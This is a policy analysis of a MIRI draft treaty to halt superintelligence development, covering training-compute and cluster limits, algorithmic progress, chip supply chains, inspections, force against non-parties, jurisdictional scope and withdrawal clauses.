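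These are cautious assumptions. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of top speed, as in the earlier example of a 10^25 run, the same chips would need 18 days for the small model and five years for the banned size. Under either set of assumptions, someone who hid 16 chips could train a small model fairly quickly but would need years to reach the banned size.

Larger clusters are much faster, and the drafters planned the search for them accordingly:

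| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule is sensible, because authorities would find each cluster at about the time it could finish a banned run. But it conflicts with the treaty text, which gives parties 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. A government that followed the schedule would be in breach from day 121, and other parties could not easily tell whether its shortfall was honest or deliberate. Separate legal deadlines for each size of cluster would fix this.

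The draft also has no cut-off date in the past, so its ban on splitting up or reassigning chips to escape the count begins only when the treaty takes effect. This leaves the gap that the Soviet Union used during the CFE talks. The drafters recommend checking several years of sales records, which would reveal missing chips but would not oblige anyone to bring them back.

The definition of a cluster is more careful. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if they have a fast connection, or if they work on the same job. A cluster is also over the limit if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This makes it much harder to repeat what Nvidia did with the H20, a chip with low speed and plenty of memory. If only speed counted, a buyer could own 106 H20s without exceeding the limit. Each has 96 GB of memory, so the memory rule lowers that to 13.

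Developers might also try to spread one training run over many small sites. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and it restricts research into distributed training methods. Distributed training on hidden chips would therefore violate the treaty rather than exploit a gap in its scope, though inspectors might struggle to detect it. In April 2026, MIRI published a post on catching such operations.

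### How a fixed limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a run at a fixed limit L can match a run of L × g^t at the start. The drafters use a factor of three a year, from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years into the treaty would match a run of 10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when it began.

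The true rate may be higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter an estimate almost tenfold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time until 10^24 does what 10^26 did |
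|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 10^27 | 2 years |
| 16× | 4 × 10^27 | 20 months |
| 60× | 2 × 10^29 | 14 months |

The rates in the bottom rows are probably too high. MIRI's higher estimate rests on how much less computation newer models need to match older ones' benchmark scores, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered it too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Developers also made these gains while their computing budgets were growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help mainly at large scale. Under a cap, developers would have less chance to find or use such improvements. But even the slowest rate would make the treaty's limits obsolete within a few years.

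The CTB could lower the limits to keep up, but then the cluster limit would have to fall as well. If it fell by a factor of three each year, 16 chips would become about five after one year, two after two, and 0.6 after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then inspectors would have to look for groups of two to six PCs. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

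Article VIII of the draft treaty is meant to stop the progress itself. Parties must ban or supervise research that would "significantly increase" models' capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed. The article also covers more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a gap, because a threefold gain in a year can come from twelve monthly improvements of about 10 per cent each. None of these would be dramatic, but together they would undo the limit as surely as one breakthrough.

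MIRI wrote another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version has no such gap, because it restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or more efficient. That wording would also cover a great deal of ordinary computer science, and governments would find it harder to accept.

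The draft's list of approved techniques does more to prevent erosion. A developer who discovers a better method may not use it in any run above 10^22 FLOP until the CTB adds it to the list. If the list did not change, lawful runs at the limit would improve only through better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most recent progress. Hidden runs and runs in states outside the treaty could use every new method.

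### Clauses that answer earlier evasions

Several clauses would have stopped conduct that defeated older agreements or got round the chip controls:

| Earlier conduct | Clause in the draft |
|---|---|
| German firms designed submarines in the Netherlands | VIII(4): parties may not fund, host, supervise or equip prohibited research |
| A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya | VI(4): parties may not sell AI chips or the machines that make them without the CTB's approval, and outsiders can expect refusal |
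| The Soviet Union ran weapons plants under civilian labels | II(2): an unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner calls it |
| China built missiles outside the INF Treaty | XII: parties may act against states that have not joined |
| North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear plants | XV: a state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters before it leaves |

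Article VI is the most promising of these, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, in a handful of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the smallest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the fast memory the chips need. When a supplier dropped out, Khan could turn to another metalworking firm, but no other firm can replace TSMC or ASML. China is trying to develop its own version of each step, and MIRI describes its progress as slow.

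The two founders do not control this supply chain alone. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are based in other countries, and a treaty does not bind states that have not accepted it. The United States could still rely on its export rules, which already cover many foreign-made chips. MIRI recognises the problem and names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary members.

Article VI would also give chip sales between parties "a presumption of approval", so China could expect to buy the chips that the United States now withholds, as long as they went to monitored sites. That is a strong reason for China to join, and also for American politicians to object. The United States could still refuse to sell chipmaking machines, because those sales need the consent of the whole Council.

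Export controls don't affect chips that are already abroad. If Malaysia stayed out of the treaty, the roughly 2,400 chips that Chinese engineers reportedly used there in 2025 could perform 10^24 FLOP in five days and 10^25 in seven weeks. MIRI expects such stocks to shrink as chips wear out and become outdated, but that will take years, and in the meantime better methods will let the remaining chips do more.

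### Taiwan

Taiwan has the factories that matter most to the draft treaty, but it probably could not sign, because China claims it as its territory and most governments, including the American one, do not recognise it as a state. In their notes on Article III, the drafters propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects its reactors under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the AI treaty's principles and admit inspectors.

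The paper describes Taiwan as keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having signed it, which is not quite right. The government in Taipei signed in 1968 and ratified in 1970, before it lost China's seat at the United Nations. After losing the seat, it agreed to continue on the same terms. Taiwan has made no such promise on AI. Inspections did not prevent Taiwan from working secretly on a bomb, and the United States made it stop in 1988, after a senior scientist had defected. The arrangement worked because Taiwan depended on American protection, as it still does.

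A more serious difference is who would receive the information. The IAEA keeps industrial secrets confidential. Under Article X of the draft, the CTB must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If the CTB monitored TSMC's plants, China, which threatens to take Taiwan by force, would receive details of the island's most valuable industry. Taiwan would probably refuse unless the treaty made an exception for it, for example by letting inspectors report only the number of chips and where they went.

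### Does "within its jurisdiction" reach a foreign subsidiary?

The notes on Article VIII describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Paragraph 4 forbids parties to fund, supervise, host or equip prohibited research, so no state could escape responsibility by blaming the other two. This works well if all three states have joined.

The paragraph is weaker if the chips are in a state that has not joined the treaty, because it is addressed to states. It forbids a government to fund research abroad but does not mention a private company that does so. MIRI reads it more broadly, as making such help unlawful for "Parties and their persons" anywhere, but those words are not in the clause. A separate paragraph requires each party to prevent prohibited research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", and the limits on training in Article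 IV use the same phrase.

Suppose an American company owns a subsidiary in a country that has not joined the treaty. The subsidiary trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using its own staff and chips and only methods known before the treaty. Because the training uses no new method, it is not prohibited research, so the ban on assistance does not apply. The United States is in breach only if the subsidiary is within its jurisdiction.

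A foreign subsidiary is probably not under the jurisdiction of its parent company's home state. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as belonging to the state where it is incorporated, not to the state of its shareholders. The United States does apply its sanctions on Cuba and Iran to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, but other governments have objected to this for decades. The 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention cover "jurisdiction or control", which would make it easier to include subsidiaries, but the draft treaty leaves out "or control".

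The counter-argument rests on Article I, which forbids parties to "permit" activities that bring superintelligence materially closer and does not limit this duty to their own territory. A government that knowingly let a parent company finance the run would arguably be permitting it. And if engineers at headquarters ran the training remotely, the parent would be conducting it and Article IV would apply. However, a run by a subsidiary with its own staff would most likely be lawful, which is the same kind of scope gap as the Dutch submarine company. American chip controls already avoid this gap because they depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

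Researchers can move as well. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to try to stop its nationals from leaving to train foreign forces, and the MIRI draft has no equivalent. It provides for interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics and monitoring where they work. The version that accompanies the book would also track their "whereabouts". MIRI suggests that researchers who move to a country outside the treaty should risk arrest. But the draft doesn't require parties to make emigration a crime, and many democracies would refuse to.

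### Rented chips and inference

Under the draft, non-parties could not buy AI chips but could rent them. The drafters say in their notes on Article VI that the CTB would monitor rented chips like any others, so a customer abroad could not use them for banned training. They add that parties could ban rental to non-parties if necessary.

Monitoring does not stop a tenant from running existing models, because the treaty allows it. A developer in a country outside the treaty could rent chips to run a strong model and distil it at home. By the earlier estimate, one case of distillation took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the limit for reporting. Sixteen H100s could do that much in five days. The new model would seldom be better than the one it learned from, so this route spreads existing capabilities more than it advances them.

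The treaty places almost no limits on inference, even for parties. Article VII lets the CTB slow the connections between chips so that chips used for inference cannot train. This hampers training much more than inference, and the CTB has no general power to restrict what people do with an existing model. The drafters deliberately left inference mostly unrestricted because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI and thought that controls on inference would be far more intrusive. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much toward building superintelligence by themselves.

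Models have improved a lot since August 2025, so that last reason may no longer hold. The drafters anticipated this and wrote that a treaty would also have to control inference if a model could do catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI research. MIRI returned to the subject in August 2026 with a project on what inference scaling means for limits on training.

The draft is also inconsistent about inference. According to the notes, the research ban covers better inference methods, but the clause itself names only training methods. Article XIII lets the CTB test models that developers train under the treaty but not models that existed before it, which would include the strongest in the world. A new way of prompting those older models could make them more dangerous, and the CTB would have no clear right to check. Extending Article XIII to every model that a party runs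 at a declared site would close this gap with little added burden.

### Who can block an inspection

Article X allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The inspected state must grant access within 24 hours, and during that time officials from other parties may search vehicles leaving the site. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory or an ally's.

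The drafters modelled this clause's inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the rule that makes them hard to refuse. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presents older treaties as evidence that governments have done similar things, and concedes that some had flaws.

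The version for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such veto, and a council of 15 states would approve inspections by majority. The later draft gives up that advantage because its drafters expect both powers to insist on a large say. They also expect each power to rely mainly on its own intelligence services, which the treaty protects from interference.

The veto matters less at declared sites, where the CTB would be present all the time. If a power refused an inspection at an undeclared site, the other would have only its suspicions and satellite imagery to go on, as the United States did with the Soviet Union after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Under this treaty, though, a refusal would itself be strong evidence that something was wrong.

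Military sites are another weak point. Article VII allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and relies more on automatic monitoring there. Without this exception, neither government would sign. But a state that wanted to cheat would presumably put its project at a military site, and the drafters admit that intelligence services may not be able to see inside one.

### Force against states that have not joined

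Article XII allows any party to act against a state or company, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence. The action may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

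The drafters think governments that understood the danger would use force even without a written rule, and that having one would deter better and leave less room for abuse. MIRI presents the whole agreement as a way to avoid war, by giving frightened governments other things to try first. The argument has some merit, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 with no agreed rules about when to start or stop.

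The legal basis for using force against a state outside the treaty is weak. The drafters cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and even lawyers who accept striking first usually require that an attack be imminent. Two governments cannot remove a third state's protection from force by signing a treaty with each other, and under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other agreement. The precedents the drafters cite mostly show that states have used force, not that doing so was lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

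The threshold for a strike is also low, because Article II treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A university in a non-party state would qualify as a target if it repeated DeepSeek's 2024 training run. The article requires the response to be proportionate, but the attacking state first judges whether it is. The Council reviews that judgment afterward by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against its own strike.

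Strikes could also escalate. A non-party might have nuclear weapons or an ally that does, and it would have made no promise not to retaliate. Strikes on parties are no safer. The treaty would require China not to treat an American attack on a Chinese data centre as aggression, and neither government is likely to sign that. Force can also destroy information that a treaty depends on. After the bombing in Iran, inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. And a strike can stop a training run, but it cannot destroy a finished model if someone has already copied the weights.

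MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats states that defy a ban on dangerous technology. North Korea got the bomb despite sanctions, as MIRI acknowledges elsewhere, and the campaign against Iran led to a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz. These cases suggest pressure and sabotage can delay a programme, sometimes for many years. Delay is more useful if a treaty is meant to give safety researchers time than if it must prevent anyone from ever succeeding, and the draft treaty has both aims.

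Requiring the Security Council's approval would make the use of force lawful. The draft lists an appeal to the Council as one of several options, but could make it the normal route. If the United States and China agreed, only Russia, Britain and France could veto the action. Any of them might, and the treaty's two founders would then have to choose between violating the UN Charter and relying on sanctions.

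## Ways to define who and what an AI treaty covers

Sanctions and force are ways to deal with states that stay outside a treaty. Drafters can also make the treaty cover more by tying its limits to something other than where the computers are. They can choose among five bases: territory, the developer's nationality or ownership, the chip's origin, access to the parties' markets, and the people who do the work.

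To compare them, suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The United States, China, the European Union and the countries that make advanced chips have joined. One country with large data centres, called the host here, has not. Five things then happen:

- **Moved run:** an American developer trains a 10^25 FLOP model in its own data centre in the host country.
- **Shell company:** the developer sets up a company there with local directors, which rents chips from a local cloud firm for the same purpose.
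- **Emigrants:** twenty of the developer's researchers resign, move to the host country and start their own company with local money.
- **Foreign model:** a host-country company with local staff trains a model and sells it in the parties' markets.
- **Orbit or sea:** the developer puts its data centre on a satellite in the host's registry, or on a ship that flies the host's flag.

### Territory

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, covers about as much as a treaty based on territory can. Under Article VII, each party must prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention bans, both on its territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction. It must also not permit the banned activities "in any place under its control".

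The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches individuals and companies mainly through national law. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London group that helps governments draft such laws, describes the duty to confine toxic chemicals to peaceful purposes anywhere under a party's jurisdiction or control. A checklist for legislators from the OPCW, the body that runs the convention's inspections, includes a requirement that individuals and companies report to a national office. Decades after the convention took effect, dozens of parties still had incomplete laws.

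Territory is the easiest basis to enforce, because police and inspectors can go there. But the training in all five situations takes place outside the parties' territory, so a treaty based on territory alone would cover none of them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to make territorial rules matter to outsiders. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their AI regulation met its standards. Parties would refuse imports from uncertified countries if those imports contained AI or relied on it in production. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

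The idea has a precedent in aviation, where the American regulator rates foreign governments on how well they oversee their airlines. It lowered Mexico's rating in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. But Mexican airlines needed those routes, and the host would value a certificate only as much as it needed the parties' chips or customers. Certification therefore depends on the chip and market bases to be effective. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict what the host's army trains.

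### The developer's nationality or ownership

A government has strong powers over a company based on its soil, wherever that company does business, and can use them quickly. In July 2026 War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, described an American order that had effectively banned two of the country's most capable AI models worldwide. The order followed a 24-hour scramble over a reported way round the models' safeguards, and it applied even to employees of their developer, Anthropic. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

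Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Such constraints would suit a treaty that covers companies based on who owns them, because an auditor can follow a company's records to any country where it has servers. Their companion essay, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, both have a reason to bind their own developers. A third country that hosts those developers' servers may have a reason not to bind them, since it gains ground while the United States and China hold back.

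Covering companies according to who owns them works less well when the host country objects. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies on their soil to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. Britain and France were allies, and a country that had refused to join a treaty would probably cooperate even less.

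A safer design would put the duty on the parent company. Its home government would fine or prosecute it if any company it owned, funded or directed exceeded the limit. The host country could not block a fine on a company in California. Investigators would still have to find out who really owned the shell company, and its local directors would have been chosen to make that difficult. The rule would not cover the emigrants or the foreign model, because neither involves a company from a party to the treaty.

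### The chip's origin

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards. The proposal is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's limit on nuclear exports. A state that had been cut off could buy chips again once it complied.

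Belfield argues that AI chips are a better target for an agreement than nuclear goods. The dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, leaving almost all of the trade alone. It could begin with a register based on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits and on-chip security features would follow, and the parties would withhold chips from non-participants only in the last phase. Belfield expects states to join partly because none would want to supply a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, that undercut its own rules.

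This basis can cover all five situations, because the seller's conditions apply wherever the chip goes. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list tools for enforcing these conditions, including chain-of-custody records, checks on buyers and proof of a chip's location after sale. They also propose offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed. That would be especially useful in orbit or on the high seas, where inspectors rarely go. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms, particularly those that alter hardware, are not ready.

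The main weakness is the stock of chips that buyers already own. Belfield thinks stockpiling is difficult because chips soon become outdated. That is true in a race, where a company with old chips falls behind. But under a fixed limit, old chips stay useful for as long as they run, because the owner needs only enough of them to exceed the limit. The 2,400 or so chips that Chinese engineers reportedly rented in Malaysia could exceed it in five days.

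Belfield also thought smuggling was small and insignificant, but he wrote before the much larger estimates of 2025 appeared. His proposal offered China a way to get chips that export controls then withheld. That offer is worth less now that the United States considers sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case.

### Access to the parties' markets

A treaty can also put pressure on non-parties by restricting their trade with parties. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* names it among the precedents for an AI treaty. From 1990 its parties could not import chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it covered, from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The ban also covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators.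 A non-party could avoid these restrictions if the parties decided that it was meeting the protocol's limits anyway, which is close to what Trager and colleagues call certification.

Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by September 2009, but how much the trade ban contributed is disputed. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that it was essential because each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the rest, until none could afford it. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992, fits that account.

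China and India fit this explanation less well. They had large home markets, and they held out until the parties agreed in June 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies were already bringing substitutes to market. The trade ban probably drew in countries that depended on exports, while large countries that could have managed without that trade joined because of the money.

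The Chemical Weapons Convention has trade limits too, graded by danger:

| Chemicals | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as nerve agents | Banned |
| Schedule 2, such as some ingredients of nerve agents | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

These limits had some effect in the United States. The chemical industry warned in the 1990s that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect. The limits did not persuade Egypt, Israel or North Korea, whose reasons for staying out were military.

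If the United States, China and the EU all closed their markets to developers that broke an AI treaty's rules, few commercial developers could ignore it, because the three account for about 60 per cent of the world's economic output. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign models sold in Europe. But a market rule like this one takes effect only when a model goes on sale, after the training that the treaty was meant to prevent, and it misses models that an army or a company keeps to itself.

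The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would also be hard to enforce on goods that AI helped to make. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that they could not feasibly ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. A customs officer similarly could not tell whether an engineer had used a forbidden AI model to design a car.

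### The people who do the work

Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must also extend its criminal law to banned acts that its nationals commit anywhere. A Dutch chemist who made nerve agent in a non-party state would therefore commit a crime under Dutch law. The duty covers only individuals, so a party need not prosecute its companies for what they do abroad. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 went further and also covered acts abroad by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom.

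American export rules show that such duties can work quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, companies were taking American staff off that work.

Nationality is the only basis that covers emigrants because of who they are, and how many it covers depends on their citizenship. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China and 37 per cent from the United States, judging by where they took their first degree. On that rough measure, a treaty that included both countries would cover three-quarters of them.

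Researchers can change nationality, however, and a government cannot punish people it cannot arrest. A Dutch court convicted Abdul Qadeer Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information about uranium enrichment, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons. He was running Pakistan's enrichment plant throughout. Governments also cannot generally forbid researchers to leave, because human rights law protects the right to leave any country, with narrow exceptions for reasons such as national security.

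Giving people good work at home is an alternative. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow, financed largely by the United States, the EU and Japan, paid tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar scheme for AI researchers would cost far more per person, because companies pay them much more than post-Soviet Russia paid its physicists.

### Registries in orbit and at sea

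No state owns outer space or the high seas, so international law assigns jurisdiction there by registration. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that has an object on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. A ship on the high seas is, with few exceptions, subject only to the state whose flag it flies. A data centre in either place is therefore legally much like one in the territory of the state that registered it.

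Companies have begun to put AI chips in orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 on board in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator to approve up to a million data-centre satellites. A cluster of useful size would be hard to hide. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need 13 megawatts. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, and panels that convert a quarter of it would have to cover some 38,000 square metres, more than five football pitches. An operator could spread the panels over many satellites, but other states could see the satellites working in formation.

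Inspectors cannot visit such a cluster, so the best time to control it is before launch. Space law helps because only a launching state may register a space object. That term includes any state that launches the object, arranges the launch or provides the launch site. If an American rocket carried the host's satellite, the United States would be a launching state too, and the two governments would have to agree on who registered it. The Outer Space Treaty also makes each state responsible for its private companies' activities in space. An AI treaty could forbid parties to launch computing hardware that inspectors had not approved. If the United States and China joined, the ban would cover most of the world's launches, and the host would need its own rocket or a launch from another non-party.

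The sea is harder to control. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which readily register foreign-owned ships, have about 45 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. Even if they joined the treaty, an owner could switch to another flag, as the operators of many tankers carrying Russian oil did by moving to registries such as Gabon's.

Geography limits the problem a little. A fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast generally comes under the coastal state's jurisdiction, and a data centre at sea needs a great deal of power. In 2000, HavenCo opened a data centre on a wartime fort off the English coast. The fort's occupants claimed that it was an independent country, but Britain had extended its territorial waters past it in 1987. HavenCo attracted few customers and had shut down by 2008.

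### The five situations compared

This table shows whether each basis would cover the training run or at least the resulting model. "New chips" means chips the parties sold under the treaty's conditions.

| Situation | Territory | Ownership | Chip origin | Markets | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved run | No | Yes | New chips | Only on sale | Parties' nationals |
| Shell company | No | If investigators trace the owner | New chips, if the conditions cover rental | Only on sale | Parties' nationals |
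| Emigrants | No | No | New chips | Only on sale | Until they change nationality |
| Foreign model | No | No | New chips | Yes, but after training | No |
| Orbit or sea | No, if the host is the registry state | Yes | New chips | Only on sale | Parties' nationals |

Defining a treaty's scope by chip origin covers the most cases, while defining it by ownership deals best with old chips when the developer comes from a country in the treaty. Together they cover training runs moved abroad, data centres in orbit or at sea and, with good investigators, shell companies. Covering people as well is worthwhile because those who emigrate may find old chips to rent. Only market access rules can influence a foreign company that already has its chips, and they work only if the company wants customers.

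If a local developer in a non-party country trains a model on chips it already owns, employs only local staff and never sells the model to anyone in a party country, none of the five bases brings it under the treaty. The parties can only persuade that country to join, put pressure on it, or decide what to do if it catches up.

### When a non-party catches up

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how parties should be able to leave an agreement in a hypothetical case. The NATO members and China have agreed to cap training compute, but some states with weaker AI industries have stayed out. One of those states then buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them.

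Finke thinks the parties should be free to act before the newcomer can catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take twelve. He therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal. This is at the short end of normal practice, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. He says parties could use a longer period if they were able to reliably foresee or prevent such a build-up.

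Finke's second reason for an exit clause is that governments' views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and a party that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. General treaty law offers little alternative, because Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal for a "fundamental change of circumstances" only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests that a non-party's realistic chance of overtaking the parties could count as such a change, but everyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee it.

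A four-month notice period may be too long. If the parties noticed the construction site two months after work began, they would still be bound for two months after the data centre could open. His estimate also assumes a limit so high that a training run at the limit would need a huge new data centre. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the host could match the parties with chips it already has, and no notice period would help.

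A short notice period also makes the parties less safe from one another. The United States and China would keep their large data centres under the treaty, so either could give notice and start a huge training run four months later. The MIRI draft would require twelve months' notice and make a departing state hand over or disable its clusters before it leaves. This protects the parties from each other but leaves them slow to respond to an outsider.

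Parties could avoid that choice by agreeing in advance to raise the limit together. The London naval treaty of 1936 capped battleships at 35,000 tons but let its parties build larger ones if a non-party did. Japan had refused to join and would not disclose its plans, so in June 1938 Britain, the United States and France raised the cap to 45,000 tons and kept the rest of the treaty. A similar clause in an AI treaty could raise the limit only to the level the non-party had reached, and inspections would continue. But one determined non-party could push the limit up for everyone, which would defeat a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

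### Sovereignty and trade law

Governments may resent a treaty that punishes them for not signing. The parties can answer that they are restricting only their own trade, which places no obligation on non-parties. A more serious complaint is that a treaty can treat states unequally. Belfield admits that critics could see the Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as unfairly dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He thinks large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might object. An AI treaty could avoid much of this complaint by applying the same limit to every party, including the United States and China.

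An international monopoly on AI development would require less invasive monitoring than a less centralised system but might erode national sovereignty, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Many scholars and policymakers of the early nuclear era preferred such a monopoly for atomic energy. The study concludes that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or a system based on verification is most feasible. However, governments that hesitate to admit inspectors seem unlikely to hand over their AI industries.

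World trade rules generally forbid members to ban imports from some countries but not others, with exceptions for protecting human life and national security. No government ever challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade ban in a formal trade dispute. The United States lost a case in 1998 over its ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, because it applied the ban in a discriminatory way. It kept the ban, became more flexible about how other countries could comply, and won in 2001. An AI import ban would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge if any country could earn certification on equal terms, whether or not it had joined the treaty.

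Chip export bans rely more on the World Trade Organization's security exception, whose limits are unsettled. China filed a complaint there against the American chip controls in December 2022. The organization's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. Retaliation is a bigger risk than litigation. In 2025, China's threat to restrict rare earth exports helped persuade the United States to suspend part of its own controls within weeks.

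### China's chip industry and weak local enforcement

Rules based on chip origin become weaker as China makes more of its own chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each is about 80 per cent as fast as an Nvidia H100, so the planned output would equal roughly 480,000 H100s. This is far below Nvidia's output, but even 10,000 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours.

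Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American and allied hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, though they say that Claude largely wrote the section containing this figure. They would use that time to deny China chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use the same leverage to get an agreement. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage mutual throttling.

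Salib's approach fits a treaty better, because an agreement on chip origin needs China as a party. Otherwise, China could sell chips to anyone the parties had cut off. If it joined, it would have to register its factories' output and refuse to supply the host. To bring China in, the United States would have to offer equal limits, and probably chips, while American chips were still worth having.

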